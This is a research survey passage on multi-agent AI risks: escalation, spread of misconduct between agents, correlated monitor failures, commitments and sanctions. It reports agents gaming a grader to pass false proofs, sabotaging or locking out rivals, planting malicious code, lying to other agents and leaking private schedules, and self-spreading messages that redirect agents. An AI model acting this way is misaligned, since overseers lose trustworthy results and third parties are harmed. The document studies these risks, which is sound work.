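Jensen and colleagues also found that models often contradict themselves. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent could easily mistake such random variation for a change of intention.

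### Does greater capability calm conflict?

In the migration experiment, newer and more capable models made peace more often, which gives some reason for optimism. But those models also had newer alignment training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from that of training. Anthropic doubts that capability is the cause. It points out that Mythos-class agents often locked their rivals out before making peace, and it regards sociable behaviour as largely separate from other abilities.

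Results from a simpler game suggest the opposite. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, with any attack ending the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma but gave no numerical payoffs. Each condition had 80 games, 20 for each of four models.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
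|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% |

Across all conditions, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, compared with 75% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini and 32.5% for Claude Sonnet. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before any agent had taken an action that another could misread. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that it "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff".

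That argument is weaker if the game may last a long time. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, lasting peace is worth 30 points and a successful surprise attack only 5, so an agent should strike first only if it thinks the other is more than 96% likely to attack immediately. This assumes the ranking applies to each round. If the agent takes it to cover the whole game, the choice becomes a single-round prisoner's dilemma and attacking is always better. GPT-5 may have read the ranking as covering the whole game, while Sonnet, which never went to war in the basic version, may have applied it to each round.

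Messages helped in Chupilkin's game, as they did between the coding agents. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one round in advance. But 27 of the 34 wars that still happened were one-sided, so messages did not protect an agent whose partner attacked anyway.

A more capable agent is probably better both at working out what a rival wants and at defeating it. Training and instructions influence which of these abilities it uses. More capable agents can also act faster, which leaves people less time to intervene. An operator who checked only at the end of a four-hour Mythos 5 episode would usually find a truce, and might never learn that one agent had locked out the others earlier.

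## Spread of bad conduct and correlated failure

An agent in Anthropic's migration experiment may have turned to sabotage because a rival had sabotaged its work, or because any copy of that model would have done so in the same position. Similarly, when many agents misbehave at once, the bad conduct may have spread between them through messages and shared files, or a shared cause, such as a flaw in their common model or a misleading file they all read, may have affected each of them separately. Cutting off communication stops the spread between agents but does not remove a shared cause.

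It can be hard to tell afterwards whether misconduct spread between agents or arose in each one separately. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) discusses how so many OpenAI agents came to use the same message board before the attack on Hugging Face. A hidden channel, similar task instructions or independent discovery could each explain it. Rerunning the same agents without any contact would help, because misconduct that still appears can't have come from a peer.

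### A simple model of contagion

Suppose an agent that has started to cheat deals with ten others before it stops, and converts each of them with a probability of 8%. It converts 0.8 agents on average, a number that epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R. Those agents convert another 0.64, and so on, for a total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

If the probability of spread is 20%, each cheating agent leads an average of two others to cheat (R = 2), so the number of new cheats doubles at each step on average. Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1. Even with R at 2, about 16% of outbreaks that start from a single agent end by chance.

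If a share *s* of the agents always resist, each cheat converts only R(1 − *s*) others, which is below 1 when *s* is above 1 − 1/R. The last column of the table shows the share of a large, randomly mixing population that eventually cheats if nobody resists and the outbreak takes off.

| R | Share that must resist | Share that joins in if nobody resists |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
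| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |

Agents that recover quickly also lower R, because they have less time to convert others.

Testing agents one at a time measures how often misconduct starts, which may be a poor guide to how far it spreads. Wu and colleagues tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios each. On ordinary tasks, the agents did harm at most 5% of the time. When they resumed work in which a harmful action was already under way, they carried it out 40% to 95% of the time, more often than when a user asked for the same harm directly. The researchers did not observe misconduct spreading between agents. They had written the harmful history with another model and presented it as the agent's own earlier work, so a message from a peer might have less influence.

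### Where the model misleads

The model treats each contact as a separate chance of conversion, as with a virus. An agent that reasons about what it reads might ignore one peer that breaks a rule but copy five, so the fifth contact would matter much more than the first. The evidence is mixed. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) studied how alarm spreads in a simulated evacuation, and a version of the model with such a threshold fitted no better than the simple one. That result may not apply to misconduct, because one warning is a better reason to evacuate than one cheating peer is to cheat.

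R is also less stable than it is for a disease, because it depends on whether the conduct helps with the agent's task and on what happened to agents that tried it. A receiving agent can argue back and change the sender's mind, which has no equivalent in the spread of a virus. An agent that posts in a shared library can reach the whole population at once.

### The DeepMind conjecture experiment

Google DeepMind saw this happen in an experiment it reported in September 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library. An automated grader checked each proof, and every proof that passed went into the library for the other agents to study.

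The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit. Constantin (2026) points out in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that only the grader enforced this ban. Constantin adds that the researchers had set out to study collaboration rather than cheating.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34, almost twice as fast as before, even though the remaining problems were probably harder.

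| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the flaw |

Only 14 agents cheated, but almost half of the group's results were worthless, so the share of agents that join in can be a poor measure of the damage. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it. If the problems had lasted longer, the agents that didn't know about the flaw might have learned of it.

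The flaw spread quickly because the library presented each false proof as a success. Some agents concluded that the warning about detection was a bluff. Others started cheating because solved problems disappeared from the list, so a cheat could claim a problem while an honest agent was still working on a proof. This pressure resembles a social dilemma more than an infection, since each agent lost by staying honest while others cheated.

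One whistleblower filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and refused to prove theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Another wrote on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" A third suspected that the whole exercise was a test of alignment and asked the organisers to reopen the problems. The protests failed because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and the agents had no tools for stopping the cheats or removing their proofs. The boycott may even have helped the cheats by leaving them more problems to claim.

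Far more agents protested here than in the attack on Hugging Face, where none reported to a human. The DeepMind agents had an obvious place to complain. They also all had access to the library from the start, whereas the OpenAI agents probably found their message board because they were already trying to cheat. The DeepMind result comes from a single run with one model, so the proportions could easily be different in another run.

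### Ideas designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find messages that led agents to adopt a belief or take an action and then pass the message on. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In one setting, six coding agents shared a project. In the other, agents exchanged messages in pairs, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files.

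In the paired setting, the most successful messages about actions kept spreading over many meetings. An affected agent that had saved the message in its standing instructions converted 55% of the agents it met. One that had saved it elsewhere converted 17%, mostly because it forgot to pass the message on. Since 88% of affected agents had saved it in their standing instructions, the average was about 50%. The message would therefore spread if each agent met more than two others. If each met four, R (the average number of agents that each affected agent converts) would be 2, and half the population would have to resist the message to stop the spread.

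Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests, but more capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 resisted the message about AI supremacy, yet it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for a particular action. Agents with a task were harder to infect than idle ones, and their work distracted them from infecting others.

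Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even when the researchers searched for messages that would overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the sender to delete the message from its files. If such a warning cut the chance of conversion from 50% to 1%, an affected agent would have to meet more than 100 others to keep the idea spreading.

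Messages also changed as agents retold them. After several retellings, an argument for American dominance became a note about the importance of the agents' computer system. The researchers could not get a message to spread through posts on an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, without help from a conventional computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread messages, none very successful. They conclude that the threat is real but currently limited.

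This conclusion may not extend to the kind of cheating DeepMind saw. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly tried to divert agents from their work, whereas the flaw in the grader helped agents do their assigned task. A warning about strange messages might not stop an agent from copying a useful shortcut, and an explicit ban on cheating didn't stop 14 of DeepMind's agents. Anderson suggests that prevention may have been easy partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would really arise and spread among agents. The experiments were also short, and most used two models chosen partly for their susceptibility.

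### Transmission without a visible message

A filter can block a message that tells agents to misbehave, but messages without such instructions can also influence agents. Language models form odd associations during training, so a model told to like a certain number may also be more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether this influence, called subliminal prompting, passes between agents. They arranged six copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a chain and told only the first to favour a number. Each agent then talked to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

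The preference weakened along the chain but did not always disappear. When the numbers were chosen for their link to lions, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent did so about twice as often. At the end of the chain, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, numbers associated with false answers lowered the third agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with numbers associated with true answers. Talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy more, to about 74%, compared with 79% with neutral instructions and no conversation. The study shows that a hidden influence can pass from one agent to another, but it provides little evidence that such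 an influence can cause serious misconduct. The associations also differ between models, so an influence that works on one model may have no effect on another.

### How a minority can tip a group

A group's habits can also change because a few members refuse to follow them. Suppose agents meet at random and want to use the same name for something. Each ordinary agent chooses between two names by using the one that most of its last five partners used. At first, all the agents use the old name. Then a committed group arrives that always uses the new one.

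If the committed group makes up 10% of the population, an ordinary agent rarely meets three of its members in five meetings, so use of the new name levels off at about 11%. If the group makes up 20%, about 6% of the other agents soon switch, which raises use of the new name to 25%. This makes further switches more likely, and use rises to 28%, 31% and eventually 100%. The tipping point is just under 17%. Unlike in the simple contagion model, a slight increase in the group's size around this point changes the outcome from almost no spread to full adoption.

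*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by language models. Groups of 24 or 48 agents scored points for choosing the same name as their partner and lost points otherwise. They settled on a common name without central direction. The researchers then added agents that always used an alternative name.

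The share of committed agents needed to switch the group to another name ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name it favoured. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one name without any committed agents, because the model strongly preferred the other. In experiments with people, the share needed was about 25%.

The naming game used old models, and the names had no moral significance. Agents might resist a new convention much longer if it involved lying about delivery dates. In DeepMind's experiment, seeing others cheat led five agents to cheat but 24 to protest. The naming game is more relevant to habits that agents don't regard as wrong, such as skipping a check that everyone else skips.

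### Who talks to whom

The position of the committed agents can matter more than their number. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated the naming game among 10,000 agents. Most agents had only a few contacts, but a few had up to 100. The simulation used response probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o, because running live models at that scale would have taken too much computing power. The table shows the median number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention.

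| Where the committed agents were | Share needed | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The best-connected positions | 3% | 300 |
| Random positions | 16% | 1,600 |
| The least-connected positions | 35% | 3,500 |

For most of the models, networks were also easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other. A test in which all agents mix freely can therefore make a group look safer than it is.

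Well-connected agents also matter for ordinary contagion. In an experiment in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the top 20% of spreaders caused 62% of the spread, so checking what the most widely read agents publish could prevent much of it. Ideas also spread less when agents are connected indirectly. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first affected coding agent contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest, few of the others adopted the idea.

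Fewer connections between agents don't always make a system safer. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to teams of GPT-4o agents arranged in three ways. In a star, a central agent gives instructions to specialists that don't talk to each other. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a mesh, all the agents can talk to each other. The table shows how often the teams in each arrangement completed the harmful task.

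| Type of work | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

In the browser tests, the specialists in a star saw only small, harmless-looking steps, while every agent in the mesh could see the whole request and refuse it. In the coding tests, the chain followed the usual order of design, coding, review and testing. Hagag and colleagues suspect that this order made a harmful request look like an approved specification to the later agents. The desktop tests covered only 44 tasks, so the differences there amount to a few cases.

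These tests measured obedience to a malicious user rather than the spread of misconduct between agents. They are relevant because agents receive bad ideas, and the information they need to recognise them, through the same links. The choice of model often mattered more than the team's structure. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks under any structure.

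### Why copies fail together

Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistake. Copies of a model have the same trained weights, so they respond similarly to similar situations. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model. All three were nearly identical for the 30 game-writing agents mentioned earlier, which explains why 18 of them chose the same branch name.

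Agents do little harm by choosing the same name, but the same tendency affects more important choices. When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Simultaneous defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is another example.

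Correlation makes failures happen together without changing their average number. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each fails on 1% of days, for an average of ten failures a day. If the failures are independent, the company will almost never see more than 25 in a day and can keep enough staff to deal with them. If the agents all fail together, nothing goes wrong on 99% of days, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining 1%. A company that had watched agents that fail together for a month would have a 74% chance of having seen no failures.

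Anderson worries that something in a shared environment, such as a file in a company's codebase, could make many agents misaligned at the same time. Evidence that a model has no lasting bad goal would not rule this out, because the misconduct would arise only in that context. He believes AI companies underestimate the risk. So far the argument rests mainly on the Hugging Face incident, where communication also played a part.

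Copies of the same model don't always act alike. In DeepMind's experiment with 100 copies, some cheated and others protested. Each had its own mathematical persona and history of successes and failures, which may have been enough to make them behave differently. Anthropic likewise expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because their contexts will differ.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

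Correlation matters most when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose three agents check every payment for fraud, and each misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given fraudulent payment is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases the agents behave as one, all missing the fraud or all catching it, and that otherwise they err independently. The chance that *n* agents all miss it is then

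0.1ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.1ⁿ.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. The last column uses the average correlation of about 0.68 that *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured between agents running on the same LLM.

| Agents checking | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 7.1% |
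| 3 | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.8% |

With three correlated agents, a fraud gets through 68 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and adding seven more agents barely changes how often it gets through. The exact figures depend on the assumption that agents either behave as one or err separately, but any strong correlation greatly reduces the value of extra checkers. In the prediction-market study, ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one agent got alone. A jury of agents has the same problem if its members are copies of one another.

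### Does mixing models help?

The obvious remedy for correlated failure is to use different models, and Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. But different models also share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback.

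Those correlations exaggerate how much the models' flaws overlap. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both forecasts miss by the same amount in the same direction, though neither forecaster has made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore arises because the events themselves are unpredictable.

Software gives a clearer test, because a program's output is either right or wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, probably because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and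 again found many shared failures. Mixing models can still help, but multiplying their error rates as if they were independent would underestimate how often they fail together.

Principals also have little reason to choose different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that a shared method of scoring people can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judgments would. Suppose ten companies provide the same service, and the best available model fails on 1% of days while nine others fail on 1.5%. Each company prefers the best model. If all ten choose it and every copy fails at once, customers have no working service about four days a year. If each company used a different model and the failures were largely independent, individual companies would fail slightly more often, but customers could nearly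 always switch to one that was still working.

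## Commitments, reputation and sanctions

Being able to switch models gives customers some protection when one fails, but it doesn't give agents a reason to keep their commitments. Cooperation with unreliable partners is still possible if agents can check what a partner has committed to, or if the losses from cheating reliably exceed the gains. If neither condition holds, someone has to block the harmful action.

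### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program finds the difference and defects, so B gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game lasts only one round. In the ordinary game, B can defect while A goes on cooperating. Here, B can't change its program without also changing A's move. (McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein had described the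 same program before Tennenholtz, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).)

CliqueBot is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, although comments don't affect what a program does. Two companies using CliqueBot would have to agree on its exact text, and cooperation would end if either changed its copy, even to correct a spelling mistake.

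Later programs base their choice on what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. Those in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) use mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that searches only for proofs below a set length. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, provided its proof system never proves anything false.

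Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their search limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both copies cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both copies find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate, and a high enough search limit lets both copies find that proof.

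A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses one that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. If ε is 0.05, two copies go about 20 simulations deep on average before one cooperates without simulating, and all the others then copy it. An opponent that always defects gets an average payoff of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. With three players, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations grows quickly.

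Being able to read an opponent's code doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) analyzes a game between DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, because neither can find a proof of what the other will do.

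The larger obstacle is that a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can prove from them how it will negotiate. Its principal would also have to show that the published model is the one running. Program equilibrium is therefore more practical when a model hands over a decision to a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write such programs, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

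### Contracts and mediators

Agents that can't read each other's code can still change the payoffs. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone transfers 3 points to its partner. If the partner cooperates, defecting now earns 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating. If the partner defects, cooperating now earns 3 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point for defecting. Any transfer above 2 points makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does.

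A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for agents that delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it gives a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates.

Tewolde and colleagues let language models design these arrangements. Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. On the scale where 0 means universal defection and 1 full cooperation, the average payoff was 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with mediators and 0.59 with repeated play. The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Payoffs then rose to about 1 with contracts, mediators or repeated play, but fell to 0.02 in games with none of these. A single good proposal was often enough, because the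 other agents usually voted for it.

Contracts made the agents cooperate but did not divide the gains equally. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning averaged 1.14, above the score for full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here, though its score varied a lot between games. With mediators, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, partly because it often didn't delegate even to a good one.

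Enforcement was easy in these tests because the software saw every move and transferred the points automatically. But a real contract about the quality of a dataset, for example, needs someone to judge the quality and collect the payment. Both agents also have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that payments each side promises separately don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Rejecting every contract and defecting also remains an equilibrium.

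### Shaping how others learn

An agent that learns from experience usually adjusts its strategy as though its partner's strategy were fixed. Jakob Foerster and colleagues changed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). Let *a* and *b* describe the two agents' strategies, and let *V*ᴀ and *V*ʙ be their average payoffs. B's learning moves *b* in whatever direction raises *V*ʙ, by an amount proportional to the slope ∂*V*ʙ/∂*b*. If η is the size of B's learning step, A chooses *a* to maximise

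*V*ᴀ(*a*, *b* + η ∂*V*ʙ/∂*b*).

The slope depends on *a*, so A can influence what B learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, player A cannot get player B to cooperate, because B learns to defect whatever A does. In a repeated game, A can reward B's cooperation in the next round, so that B's payoff rises as B cooperates more. When two of Foerster and colleagues' learners played each other, they developed something like tit-for-tat and cooperated, while ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting.

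An agent that shapes how another agent learns does so for its own benefit, and cooperation follows only if the other agent can shape back. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained an agent that learned to extort ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two such agents played each other, they came to cooperate. In Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), language model agents steered other learning agents into exploitable positions in competitive games and towards better joint results in cooperative ones.

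Piche and colleagues (2025) used a related method to train language models for several social dilemmas. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the models opportunistic, but this method raised the agents' joint payoffs and left them hard to exploit. Both studies trained models inside games, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed during a deal. A partner could therefore shape a deployed model only through its notes and conversation, or through the data that later versions learn from.

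### Training for cooperative dispositions

A developer can also directly train a model to take others' results into account. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi rewarded a small model for following moral rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

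*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which Anthropic replayed the incident where a Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code in a public project. Newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for the original model. That is a large improvement in how the models treat outsiders, but the replays don't test how they deal with a rival trying to exploit them.

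Tewolde and colleagues point out that giving agents good dispositions depends on users and developers who want their agents to behave well. A principal who expects to meet defectors may prefer a more selfish agent. An agent that cooperates conditionally loses little to defectors, but it can respond to a partner's conduct only if it knows what the partner has done.

### Reputation needs a lasting identity

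Suppose agents cooperate with anyone who has a clean record and defect against known cheats. An honest agent gets 3 points a round, and a cheat gets 5 once. If the cheat can open a new account for less than 2 points, it can cheat in every round and still earn more than an honest agent, so reputation doesn't deter agents that are willing to change names.

Making newcomers earn trust would discourage cheats from changing accounts. Suppose a new account has to cooperate for one round while its partner defects. A cheat that keeps changing accounts then alternates between 0 and 5 points, averaging 2.5 per round, so a patient agent does better by being honest. But every honest newcomer also gives up 3 points, and an agent that makes only one deal never gets past the trial. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

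A principal with a thousand agents can have 999 of them praise the last one, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A principal can also replace the model behind an account with one that cooperates much less, while the account keeps its good record. It makes more sense to attach the record to the principal and note which model was acting, although a dishonest principal may be able to escape a bad record by setting up a new company.

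Language models use reputation records poorly, even when the records are reliable. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. A reputation system needs this kind of punishment, but it also needs agents to reward cooperation, and these agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent therefore had little to gain by building a good record. The agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations.

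### Signed messages and records

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when agents for different people try to arrange a meeting. A harness is the software around a model, and existing harnesses mostly manage an agent's dealings with its own principal. The agents represented a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. Either all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 or one ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

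Honest agents often failed to arrange a meeting. With seven assistants and one agent running on Opus, the group never succeeded when agents kept each conversation separate, but it succeeded in 90% of runs when each agent could remember all its conversations. In some of the failures, different assistants had booked different times. A partner left waiting might record a broken promise, so a reputation system needs a way to distinguish confusion from cheating.

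Dishonest agents did more damage. In one test, an agent falsely told its partner that a clashing appointment had been cancelled. The partner acted on this in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one used Opus. The researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, so the comparison may make Opus look more resistant than it is. In another test, several students' agents each asked about one day of the professor's week and then pooled the answers. The professor's agent revealed the professor's availability and the names of events in every run.

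Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness" with five layers.

| Layer | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Sign each message, so that recipients know which agent sent it and for whom |
| Communication | Deliver group messages reliably and in order |
| Personal firewall | Check messages for missing authority, manipulation and broken rules |
| Shared norms | Fix who may speak, about what, and when a task is finished |
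| Institutions | Inspect signed records, investigate complaints and revoke access |

Signatures would prevent an agent from posing as the professor, but the student who invented the cancellation could still sign the false message. The professor could later use the signature to prove who had sent it. The requests about single days are harder to deal with because each looks harmless. Only an institution that could see several conversations would notice the pattern, and that access creates its own privacy problem.

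Nobody has tested the five layers together, but there is some evidence for parts of the idea. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test by Paul and Nandy (2026) in which checks between six agents, including signed messages, cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. Common standards are also missing, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity among the gaps. Without common standards, an agent that loses its access on one platform can join another.

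### Punishing a determined offender

A sanction deters an indifferent agent if the penalty times the chance of getting it exceeds the gain from defecting. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma, so if half of defectors are caught, the fine has to be above 4. A spiteful agent with α = 1 values the same defection at 5 points, so the fine has to be above 10. No fine deters an agent that puts no value on its own payoff.

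Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested sanctions in CoordX World, a simulated town of ten agents running on a Grok model. The town is based on an earlier one, Emergence World, where all ten Grok agents died within four days. Agents in CoordX World work, talk, vote and buy energy. They can also punch, intimidate and rob each other or set fire to buildings. One of them, Anchor, had a profile with the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

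In one study, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere. Under one set of rules, proof depended on witnesses, and reports succeeded about as often as Australian police take action over similar crimes. Under the other, every action left a signed entry in a shared record, so the system could prove any accurate report. The table shows totals from five runs under each set of rules.

| | Witnesses | Signed record |
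|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 | 36 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Sanctions after which the agent offended again | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

Anchor committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its share was 90% in an earlier study and 100% in part of a later one. Punishment had no visible effect on it. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

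The penalties may have been too low. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and that a proven report lost the offender 210. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was about 69 points with signed records and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. Even with certain proof, victims and witnesses would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make the expected penalty exceed the gain.

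Some evidence suggests, though, that Anchor wasn't weighing penalties against gains. Its reasoning treated being reported as more conflict, which its profile told it to seek, and an earlier study found no clear drop in crime when influence had no effect. Such an agent resembles the malicious one that pays the fine and carries on. Changing its instructions would probably affect its behavior more than raising the penalty.

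Reporting crimes may also have been dangerous. Agents that had reported a crime were later the victims of 32 crimes in this study and 61 in the earlier one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these crimes as retribution, but the counts alone don't show whether they were revenge or continued attacks on the same victims, since the agents with the most to report were presumably the ones Anchor attacked most.

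Blocking crimes worked much better. Across 18 runs in which the software refused all four criminal actions, it blocked 341 attempts and no crime took place. The design guaranteed this result, but only for actions that someone had thought to forbid. In a run that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their intimidation allowance and moved on to punching. The software also could not judge whether a permitted message was a lie.

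These results come from three to five short runs per condition, with one model and one agent instructed to make trouble. The agents with signed records were also warned in their prompts that every reported crime would be proven, so the warning may have deterred the agents not instructed to make trouble as much as the record did. The researchers tested a system they had designed, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

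Sanctions may work better on agents with ordinary goals. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an experiment, *Law in Silico*, in which harsher punishment lowered crime when agents made single decisions. They also mention that costly punishment helped one model's agents keep cooperating in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game. But in Ng and Shen's (2026) simulated market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court.

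### Who judges the judges?

Sanctions and central records give power to whoever runs them. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one, Anchor, host the platform. No crimes occurred while the host was honest. When the researchers made it cheat, it let through 71 crimes by Anchor, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and convicted innocent agents on all 55 of its own false reports.

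The other agents didn't defend themselves. Those from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed expelling an agent from the dishonest organisation.

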